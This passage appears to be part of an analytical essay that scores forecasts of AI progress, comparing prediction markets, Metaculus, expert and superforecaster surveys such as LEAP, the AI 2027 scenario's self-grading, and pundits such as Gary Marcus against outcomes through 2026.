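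Trend extrapolation is the more obvious rival for AI, but it needs a trend to extend, and the record of AI gold medals at the Olympiad had none. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no system had yet scored at gold level. Anyone who extended that record would have predicted no gold in 2025, the same mistake the no-change forecaster made. Extending the number of points that AI systems scored might have worked better, but a forecaster would have had to think of that measure first. Extending benchmark scores in a straight line also fails eventually, because they cannot exceed 100%.

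### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Forecasters in an older contest had already underestimated progress on benchmarks, though they overestimated other measures. In 2019 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy commissioned questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy and horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 of the 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

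Metaculus users had spread their probability over a range of possible values, and the site combined their forecasts. Prieto could then find the percentile of the combined forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should fall evenly across the percentiles. Over all 69 questions they did, but that apparent lack of bias came from errors in opposite directions:

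| Subject | Users' forecasts of progress |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Too low |
| Computing power, such as chip performance per dollar | Too high |
| Number of new papers in branches of AI research | Too high |
| Economic measures, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly too high, but within the range of chance |

Prieto doubts that the evidence can support one reading of the results, that AI got better at tests faster than it attracted money and attention. One computing measure was the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations, not AI. The number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the financial boom that followed hardly affects the results.

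The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores 0. About 30% of the tournament's forecasts scored 0 or lower. The questions may have been harder than usual, or the users may have put less effort into them, despite the prizes.

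Forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas a calibrated forecaster would see four times as many results between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th. Users who overestimated progress were therefore also overconfident.

Prieto found no sign that accuracy improved with the number of forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and he suspects that adding more to a group that large helps little. Accuracy was also no worse for questions that took about two years to resolve than for those that took less than one. An earlier, smaller contest for top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had produced better forecasts, with an average log score of 1.766 and no evidence of bias, but it included only 11 resolved numerical questions.

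In 2023 Metaculus also published a Brier score of 0.207 for its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, in reply to a claim that its forecasts were "near chance". Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and Metaculus's score was 17% lower (lower is better). A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every event either a 30% or a 70% probability would expect about the same score (0.21). Metaculus was right that its AI forecasts were better than chance, but they weren't much better, and they were less accurate than its forecasts on other subjects.

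### How much money and participation is behind AI markets

Since then, people have begun to bet large sums on AI. Traders on a prediction market buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 58 cents implies a probability of about 58%. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* cites a Wall Street Journal report that AI trading on Kalshi, one of the two largest real-money markets, grew tenfold during 2025. A Kalshi spokesperson told PYMNTS that its markets "serve as a source of truth" about events, including the progress of AI models.

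Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) is much less favorable. Its author examined markets on Kalshi and its main rival, Polymarket, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Only a few dozen were about AI, and they had about $25 million of trading, compared with $3.8 billion on markets that track wars and other risks. The author thinks the AI markets are too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. The author runs a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, which compete with prediction markets, and used to be a senior executive at Metaculus.

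The terms of the contracts support the criticism. Many are bets on which company will have the top model on a given date, as ranked by Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the answer they prefer. Participation varies widely. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31*, a page that tracks a 2025 Polymarket contract, lists 3,554 traders and $2 million of trading. Struct's *Will Microsoft have the top AI model on October 31* lists 135 traders and $59,000. Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model*, which covers the Chinese delivery company's chances in January 2026, lists 551 traders and $258,000.

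The August contract used the leaderboard without "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, while the October contract used it with style control. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically would win. A trader can profit from knowing such rules without knowing anything about how AI will develop.

### How accurate the markets are

Researchers who score prediction markets rarely report AI separately. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of calibration by subject, puts Polymarket's technology launches in an "Other" category with celebrity events and meme markets. Metaculus's newer *FutureEval spring results*, which compare professional forecasters with machines, combine AI with subjects such as gasoline prices and the weather.

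The closest thing to a recent score for AI is a category called "Science, Tech, Health". Servan-Schreiber reports figures from Brier.fyi, an independent project that scores each market halfway through its life:

| Market | Questions in the category | Brier score in the category | Brier score on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | about 28 | 0.103 | 0.165 |
| Kalshi | about 37 | 0.192 | 0.199 |

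The two sites asked different questions, so Polymarket's much better score (0.103, against Kalshi's 0.192) may not mean that its forecasts were more skilful. A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would score 0.103 if that share were about 12% and 0.192 if it were 26%. Without the actual shares, the scores don't show whether either market has any skill on these subjects. Only some of the 65 or so questions are about AI.

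Asterisk's author found that markets with more trading had more accurate prices, as the companies imply, only among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. There were too few matching questions to compare the real-money markets with Metaculus or with Manifold, a play-money site. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that the markets with the most trading on Manifold were no more accurate than others. Early prices there were also about eight percentage points too high on average, which suggests that readers should discount them.

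A Manifold question about the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, became less accurate as more people traded on it. The price was 77% with 52 traders, 51% with 206 and 38% with 318. An AI gold medal gives a Brier score of 0.05 at the first price and 0.38 at the last, where lower is better. The newer traders may have been reacting to news as well as to one another. The 38% price was still far closer than the 2.3% that superforecasters gave in 2022, as expected with three more years of evidence.

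The wording of a contract can matter more than the number of traders. In Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, 929 traders bet $1 million on Polymarket. The contract required confirmation from one of two organisations that run their own AI mathematics prizes. The last listed trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both reported gold-level results in July. The traders were probably right about how the contract would resolve, but the price was badly misleading as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which had 16 traders and a broader test, resolved "yes". Richard Borghesi, a finance researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, warns that a market may reflect only short-term sentiment or how the contract was worded.

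Some prediction-market prices may be correct because traders have inside information. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, according to Drew in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. If the traders had inside information, their bets made the price more useful to everyone else that week. But an employee who knows next week's release date may not know what AI will be able to do in two years.

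## Forecast surveys and the AI 2027 scenario

Traders on prediction markets choose which questions to bet on, and many prefer questions about next month's leaderboard to questions about anything two years away. A survey organiser can ask hundreds of people the same dated questions, including ones that few would bet on, and check all the answers when the date arrives.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

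In the last weeks of 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked its readers where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Most came through the site's newsletter and posts on X, so the sample was self-selected. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

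The last column of the table shows the change the median respondent expected divided by the change that occurred. A figure of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a lower figure means forecasters expected too little change.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
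| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 8.9 |

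On the first six questions, the median was much closer than a no-change forecast. On public concern, a no-change forecast would have won easily.

The near-perfect result on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% fell between the two groups, so a different mix of early and late answers would have moved it. Epoch AI's own writer also overreacted to o3, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

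On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters may have been right about the models and wrong about the test. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, because it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all the others would score only about 84%. (The limit isn't strict, since models that saw a problem in training can sometimes pass a faulty test.)

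The Cybench forecast was low partly because the organisers gave respondents an outdated starting value. They said the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent predicted a rise of 27 points, and the same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried.

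Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and between 111 and 149 of them did so on each question. On average over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the result. That is much better than Carlini's readers did, though it is based on only seven outcomes. Respondents were slightly too cautious about some tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, where 87% of the ranges contained the result, and badly overconfident about revenue, where 58% did.

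The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast of a higher rating was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The organisers resolved all three as "yes", which gives a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its categories. Without that question, the score improves to 0.14.

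### The revenue miss

Revenue was the respondents' largest underestimate. Here too the starting value was out of date, since OpenAI's part of the $4.7 billion dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the corrected base gives

3 × $6.4 billion = $19.2 billion

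which is still 37% below the $30.4 billion that the companies reached.

The organisers' outdated starting figure and the forecasters' underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure that respondents saw, while revenue grew to 4.75 times the corrected one. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, the product of 1.36 for the outdated figure (6.4 ÷ 4.7) and 1.40 for underestimated growth (4.75 ÷ 3.4).

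Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue rather than annualized revenue, which is higher in a growing company. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the annual total, so misreading was probably not the main cause.

These respondents were unusually optimistic about AI's progress, but they still expected far too little revenue. A reader who had discounted their forecast as hype would have been even further off.

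Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, because the benchmark forecasts were about right, a naive reading would put the world on course for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median date, but the same results support the later dates equally.

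### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey and published a review of her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and she had answered the FrontierMath question about a week before the o3 announcement. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" on revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion.

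At first she blamed her error on misreading the question as asking for total revenue for 2025, which was in fact close to $17 billion. Then she realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting value by a growth rate, so the misreading had made no difference. She could still rank highly despite her poor revenue forecast because the ranking compares forecasters with one another, and most of them missed revenue too.

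AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed a similar survey for 2026 on January 25 and can't grade most of it until the year is over. Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 include ranges, which allow a provisional check:

| Measure at the end of 2026 | Cotra's median | Her 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure by early October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task a model completes half the time (METR) | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | At least 16 hours |
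| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 169 | Not given | 167 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | About $105 billion in August, without xAI |

The revenue figure is the sum of the amounts that Reuters and The Business Times reported in August for Anthropic and OpenAI. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion, which would bring the total to about $135 billion. Her median revenue forecast will therefore probably be too low again, but this time the result should fall inside her range.

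She also listed five tasks that AI could probably do by the end of the year, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five that it probably could not, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She is about 80% confident in each forecast, so she expects to get eight of the ten right. If a task is hard to test, she will rely on friends who know AI well to judge whether AI can do it, which makes those forecasts closer to commentary than the ones in the table.

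### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

Forecasts from an older survey can be checked over a longer period. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that 10 of the 32 had become feasible in the first five and a half years and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

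| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' median answers | 0.19 |
| The same, with every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| The same, with every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| The same, with every date 1.5 times sooner or later | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| The researchers' dates assigned to the tasks at random | 0.31 |

The researchers had some idea which parts of AI would advance fastest, as Levermore inferred from the comparison with random assignment. But random assignment is an easy baseline to beat, because it keeps the confident forecasts and attaches many of them to the wrong tasks, which the Brier score penalizes heavily. A harder baseline would give every task the same probability, 28%, the researchers' own average (9 ÷ 32). That forecast would have scored about 0.22, so the researchers' skill against it was only about 0.12. Their skill was probably slightly higher than that,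 because Levermore usually rounded their probabilities down.

Many of the resolutions are debatable. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Outsiders can't know that, so Levermore counted only what laboratories had shown in public. He was 90% confident that the right number of completed tasks lay between 7 and 15. If it was 15, the researchers had underestimated progress by six tasks, and their timing would no longer look good.

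The wording of the questions also affected the answers within the same survey. When the organisers asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty hit, the median answer was ten years away. When they asked for the probability that AI would write one within ten years, the median was 27.5%. If AI had written a hit by that date, the first answer would have a Brier score of 0.25 and the second 0.53.

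### LEAP, a standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the long gap between surveys by questioning a panel regularly. It began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. The panel started with about 340 experts, including 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

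*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement among the experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The probabilities therefore depend a great deal on which expert you ask. The paper also found that the great majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

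The first results suggest that the experts underestimated the technology itself. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2026 has already proved too low.

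A reader of that report pointed out that the percentages were based on few problems. The hard part contained only 15, so the experts' 14% was a forecast of about two correct answers. When the experts answered, the best models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 went on to solve five. By the Wilson method, five correct out of 15 is consistent with an underlying success rate between about 15% and 58%. The experts were still wrong on the institute's question, which asked for the best score any model would achieve, because a single good run is enough to set that score.

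The panel also underestimated how long a task AI could complete. In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That already exceeded the public's forecast, and AI companies had more than seven months left to exceed the other two.

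Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That was roughly METR's average for 2019 to 2025, but progress had since sped up. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this measure was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, extrapolating from 1.5 hours would have given about 6 hours for the end of the year.

Early results like these are biased toward underestimates. A forecast of the year's best score can be proved too low as soon as someone beats it, but it can't be proved too high until the year ends. The full set of forecasts for 2026 may therefore look more balanced than the first few results. Even so, the panel appears to have underestimated progress in one of its longer-term forecasts. In 2025 only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath, making the benchmark too easy to be useful, by the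 end of 2030. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch AI had declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated. If the institute applies the same standard, most of the experts were wrong by more than four years.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts on the panel who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts.

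Critics have objected to the way the institute reported one of its most-quoted results. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. That was wrong for two reasons. A scenario can be the best match of three without being an accurate description. And a predicted share of votes is not a probability, as two invented experts show:

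- One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.
- The other sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

Two respondents can both answer 23% even if one is sure that the rapid scenario won't win majority support and the other gives it a 23% chance of unanimous support. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a later survey on when AI will forecast better than superforecasters. It argues that the institute's summary called superforecasters "bullish" about this and left out the qualifications in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Readers should still check the exact question before quoting a LEAP figure.

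### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

Surveys produce separate numerical forecasts, and readers have to work out how they fit together. The AI Futures Project, a research group, connected its own forecasts in a story, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research. AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

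The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a pace multiplier to measure how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, in the scenario the leading AI company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after AI 2027 was published. OpenAI was worth that much by October, about six months after publication, so the valuation moved at roughly a third of the scenario's pace (2 ÷ 6).

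| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Computing power grows quickly | It did, though perhaps not for the largest training run | Mostly on schedule |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Behind |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 | Behind |
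| AI makes AI research considerably faster | Much smaller effect than predicted | Behind |
| Leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months | Closer race than predicted |

In February 2026 the authors put the overall pace at about 65%. Their estimate in July was higher, at about 75%.

The February figure depended on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The February figure, between 58% and 66%, came from averaging within each category first, so that computing power counted only once. For example, if the seven predictions about computing power were exactly on schedule and the other eight, in three categories, were at half speed, the average of all 15 would be 73%, but the average of the four category averages would be 63%.

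The authors preferred the lower figure because they regard computing power as less informative than what AI can do with it. That is a sensible reason, and it also made their scenario look worse. The choice has large consequences for anyone who uses the multiplier to adjust the dates. The story's final acceleration starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 32 months after it. Dividing both by the pace gives new dates:

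| Overall pace | Acceleration starts | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

Two defensible ways of averaging the same 15 predictions therefore give dates for superintelligence almost a year apart. The authors think the actual dates will be later than those in the last row, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

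One verdict also depended on which version of a prediction they graded. The graph published with the story in 2025 contained an error. By METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected central version of AI 2027's model. The corrected version may be a better test of the theory, but readers in 2025 saw the one with the error. The corrected version also forecasts a very steep rise, to tasks of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. To get there from the 3.1 hours METR reported in May, the length would have to double about every six weeks. This forecast will probably prove far too high, and LEAP's 3.4 hours too low.

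The authors judged most of the story's qualitative predictions to be on schedule. As predicted, AI agents impressed people in demonstrations but failed in practice, and coding agents started to change programmers' work. The authors admit that a long passage on how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. A less successful prediction was that chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users deliberately prompted them. The authors mention "MechaHitler" as a possible counterexample, though users had partly prompted that behavior.

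Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data center construction. It points out that AI 2027's own authors estimate that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, although revenue came much closer. The objection is serious because the rest of the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. AI 2027's authors explain that they had overestimated the effect at the start. They now think AI helped researchers about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it did at the beginning of the story.

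Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts such as *AI 2027* with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. He has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published as much detail. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster the research is going.

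A pace multiplier can also make a failing scenario look as if it is only running late. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the multiplier would fall a little every month without ever reaching zero. AI 2027 would need to state in advance how low the multiplier must fall before the scenario should be abandoned. A multiplier of 65% also does not mean that the scenario was 65% accurate, or that it did better than a simple trend extrapolation.

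Even so, a story with checkable numbers lets readers see which steps are supposed to cause which others and find the step that is failing, which neither a column nor a list of separate forecasts does. In *AI 2027*, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic has already passed that revenue, but the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is reportedly seeking is well below the scenario's. People who doubted that AI companies would find enough customers should now take the story more seriously, but those who doubted that AI would greatly speed up AI research have less reason to.

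The dates in the story are not its authors' best guesses. In February, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for when coding would be fully automated was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Their dates had moved later during 2025. They moved slightly earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which added revenue and AI's effect on research speed to the evidence, and earlier again after a report from METR. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of that revision but thinks many people who shortened their timelines after the report should have done so months before.

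## Commentary and forecasts on the same questions

Gary Marcus, the State of AI Report and the LEAP panel answered different questions, so their scores can't be used to tell which forecasts AI best. A fair comparison needs a commentator and a forecaster to answer the same question, on the same date, with the same information. Close matches are rare, and even the best fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

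### Yglesias and Metaculus

Matthew Yglesias's percentages for 2021 came close. Metaculus got his permission to put some of his questions to its users, and Scott Alexander set the two lists side by side on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. They have 11 questions in common. On six of them the forecasts are within six points of each other. They differ by more on these five:

| Event in 2021 | Yglesias | Metaculus users |
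|---|---|---|
| Israel and Saudi Arabia establish diplomatic relations | 70% | 38% |
| A seat on the US Supreme Court falls vacant | 70% | 50% |
| Confirmed Covid-19 deaths by the end of December are higher in the EU than in the US | 60% | 80% |
| Apple releases no new Mac Pro with its own chips | 70% | 53% |
| Joe Biden ends the year with more approval than disapproval | 70% | 83% |

Israel and Saudi Arabia did not establish relations that year, so Yglesias's Brier score on that question was 0.49 and Metaculus's was 0.14. But Yglesias made his predictions in late December, and Metaculus opened its questions in February. In between, Biden replaced Donald Trump, whose administration had brokered similar agreements between Israel and other Arab states. The 32-point gap between the forecasts may reflect both better judgment and later news, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

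Metaculus users could also see Yglesias's numbers, but he couldn't see theirs. Users who knew little about a subject could sensibly start by copying a well-informed journalist. The close agreement on six questions is therefore weak evidence that either side was right, and the crowd's score may partly reflect his knowledge.

Asking everyone the same questions has a drawback too. Alexander points out that good pundits keep to their areas of expertise. He is a psychiatrist, and a test about Apple's chips wouldn't measure the reliability of his writing on antidepressants. He suggests, among other things, letting commentators choose their subjects and treating each claim as a bet at the prediction-market price. If the price comes from the day of publication, the commentator's claim and the market price share the same question, date and public information. Nobody can do well by predicting the obvious,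 because a contract on a near-certainty already costs almost a dollar. However, the method needs a market on the exact claim, and in 2021 most claims had none.

### When would GPT-5 appear?

Marcus's prediction that OpenAI would not release GPT-5 in 2024 can be roughly compared with a market forecast. A commenter in his dispute with Oliver Habryka reported that a market had put "GPT-5 before January 2025" at 76% in January 2024. The wording fits a monthly series listed in Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?*, but the 76% may have come from a separate Manifold question on whether GPT-5 would appear before 2025. Either way, the answer was no, since OpenAI did not announce GPT-5 until August 7, 2025.

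The traders gave a 76% chance to something that didn't happen, so their Brier score is 0.76², or 0.58, which is much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Marcus gave no probability, but how we convert his words into one hardly matters here, because any chance of "no" above the traders' 24% gives him a better score than theirs. If he meant 90%, his score is 0.01.

The dates don't quite match, because Marcus posted his prediction in March. Another commenter remembered that in May the markets' median date for GPT-5 was December 2024, which implies roughly a 50% chance by the end of the year. If the March price was between the two, the traders' Brier score was between 0.25 and 0.58, so Marcus still did better, but perhaps by a smaller margin.

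Traders also corrected themselves as the year went on. The price on Manifold had fallen to 25% in September, and traders there gave GPT-5 a 4% chance in December. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) improved too. In December 2024 their median date was July 5, 2025, about a month too early, and the true date fell within the middle half of their forecast, from May 1 to September 30. But their early forecasts lowered the combined forecast's Baseline score to 7.0, only a little better than the zero Metaculus gives for treating all possible dates as equally likely.

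Extrapolating from the gaps between earlier GPT releases would have done as well as Marcus did. OpenAI took 8 months to get from GPT-1 to GPT-2, 15 months to GPT-3 and 34 months to GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023. Another gap of 34 months would have put GPT-5 around the end of 2025, less than five months after its actual release. If the gap had doubled again, GPT-5 would have appeared in late 2028. Neither calculation puts the release in 2024. The traders had reasons to expect GPT-5 sooner than the trend implied, since investment in the field was growing quickly and Google was trying to overtake OpenAI, but they adjusted too far.

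Some commenters believed, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI had intended to call its next large model GPT-5 but found it disappointing and released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Others replied that 4.5 was the natural name because the model used about ten times the computing power of GPT-4, whereas earlier whole-number steps had meant about a hundredfold increase.

Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 complicate Marcus's victory, because the question was about a model's name. Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* kept the earlier question's rule for what would happen if OpenAI dropped its numbering and clearly had no GPT-5 on the way. o1 and o3 did not meet that condition, however capable they were. One commenter judged that the year's total progress, including o3, was probably comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So someone who read the 76% as the chance of another big advance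 in 2024 would not have been badly misled, although other commenters thought reasoning models were overrated.

Marcus was only one of many commentators. In April 2024, a speaker on the *All-In* podcast expected GPT-5 within a few weeks or months and said it would "knock our socks off". A reader who trusted that speaker would have done worse than one who trusted the market.

### Todd's comparison

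Benjamin Todd compared whole groups. In his essay of October 2026, Todd checked forecasts against 18 months of progress, starting with an article he had published in March 2025. He also used the formal forecasts that he and others made for LEAP, which he joined in August 2025, along with a survey of AI researchers and the *AI 2027* scenario. These are his main measures:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
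|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most people), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most people) | 5.7% |
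| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

(For LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported 33% for GPT-5.2, not 53%. Todd's forecast was too low on either figure.)

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". Three of Todd's own LEAP forecasts were within his stated ranges, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may still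 prove too optimistic.

Whether a prediction was wrong by "only a little" depends on how the error is measured. If an event takes 18 months instead of six, the prediction was wrong by a factor of three. Todd allowed AI about 16 months to reach 32% on FrontierMath, and it took four months or less, so he was wrong by a factor of at least four in the other direction. Measured this way, the largest error allowed for the leaders, a factor of three, is not much smaller than his.

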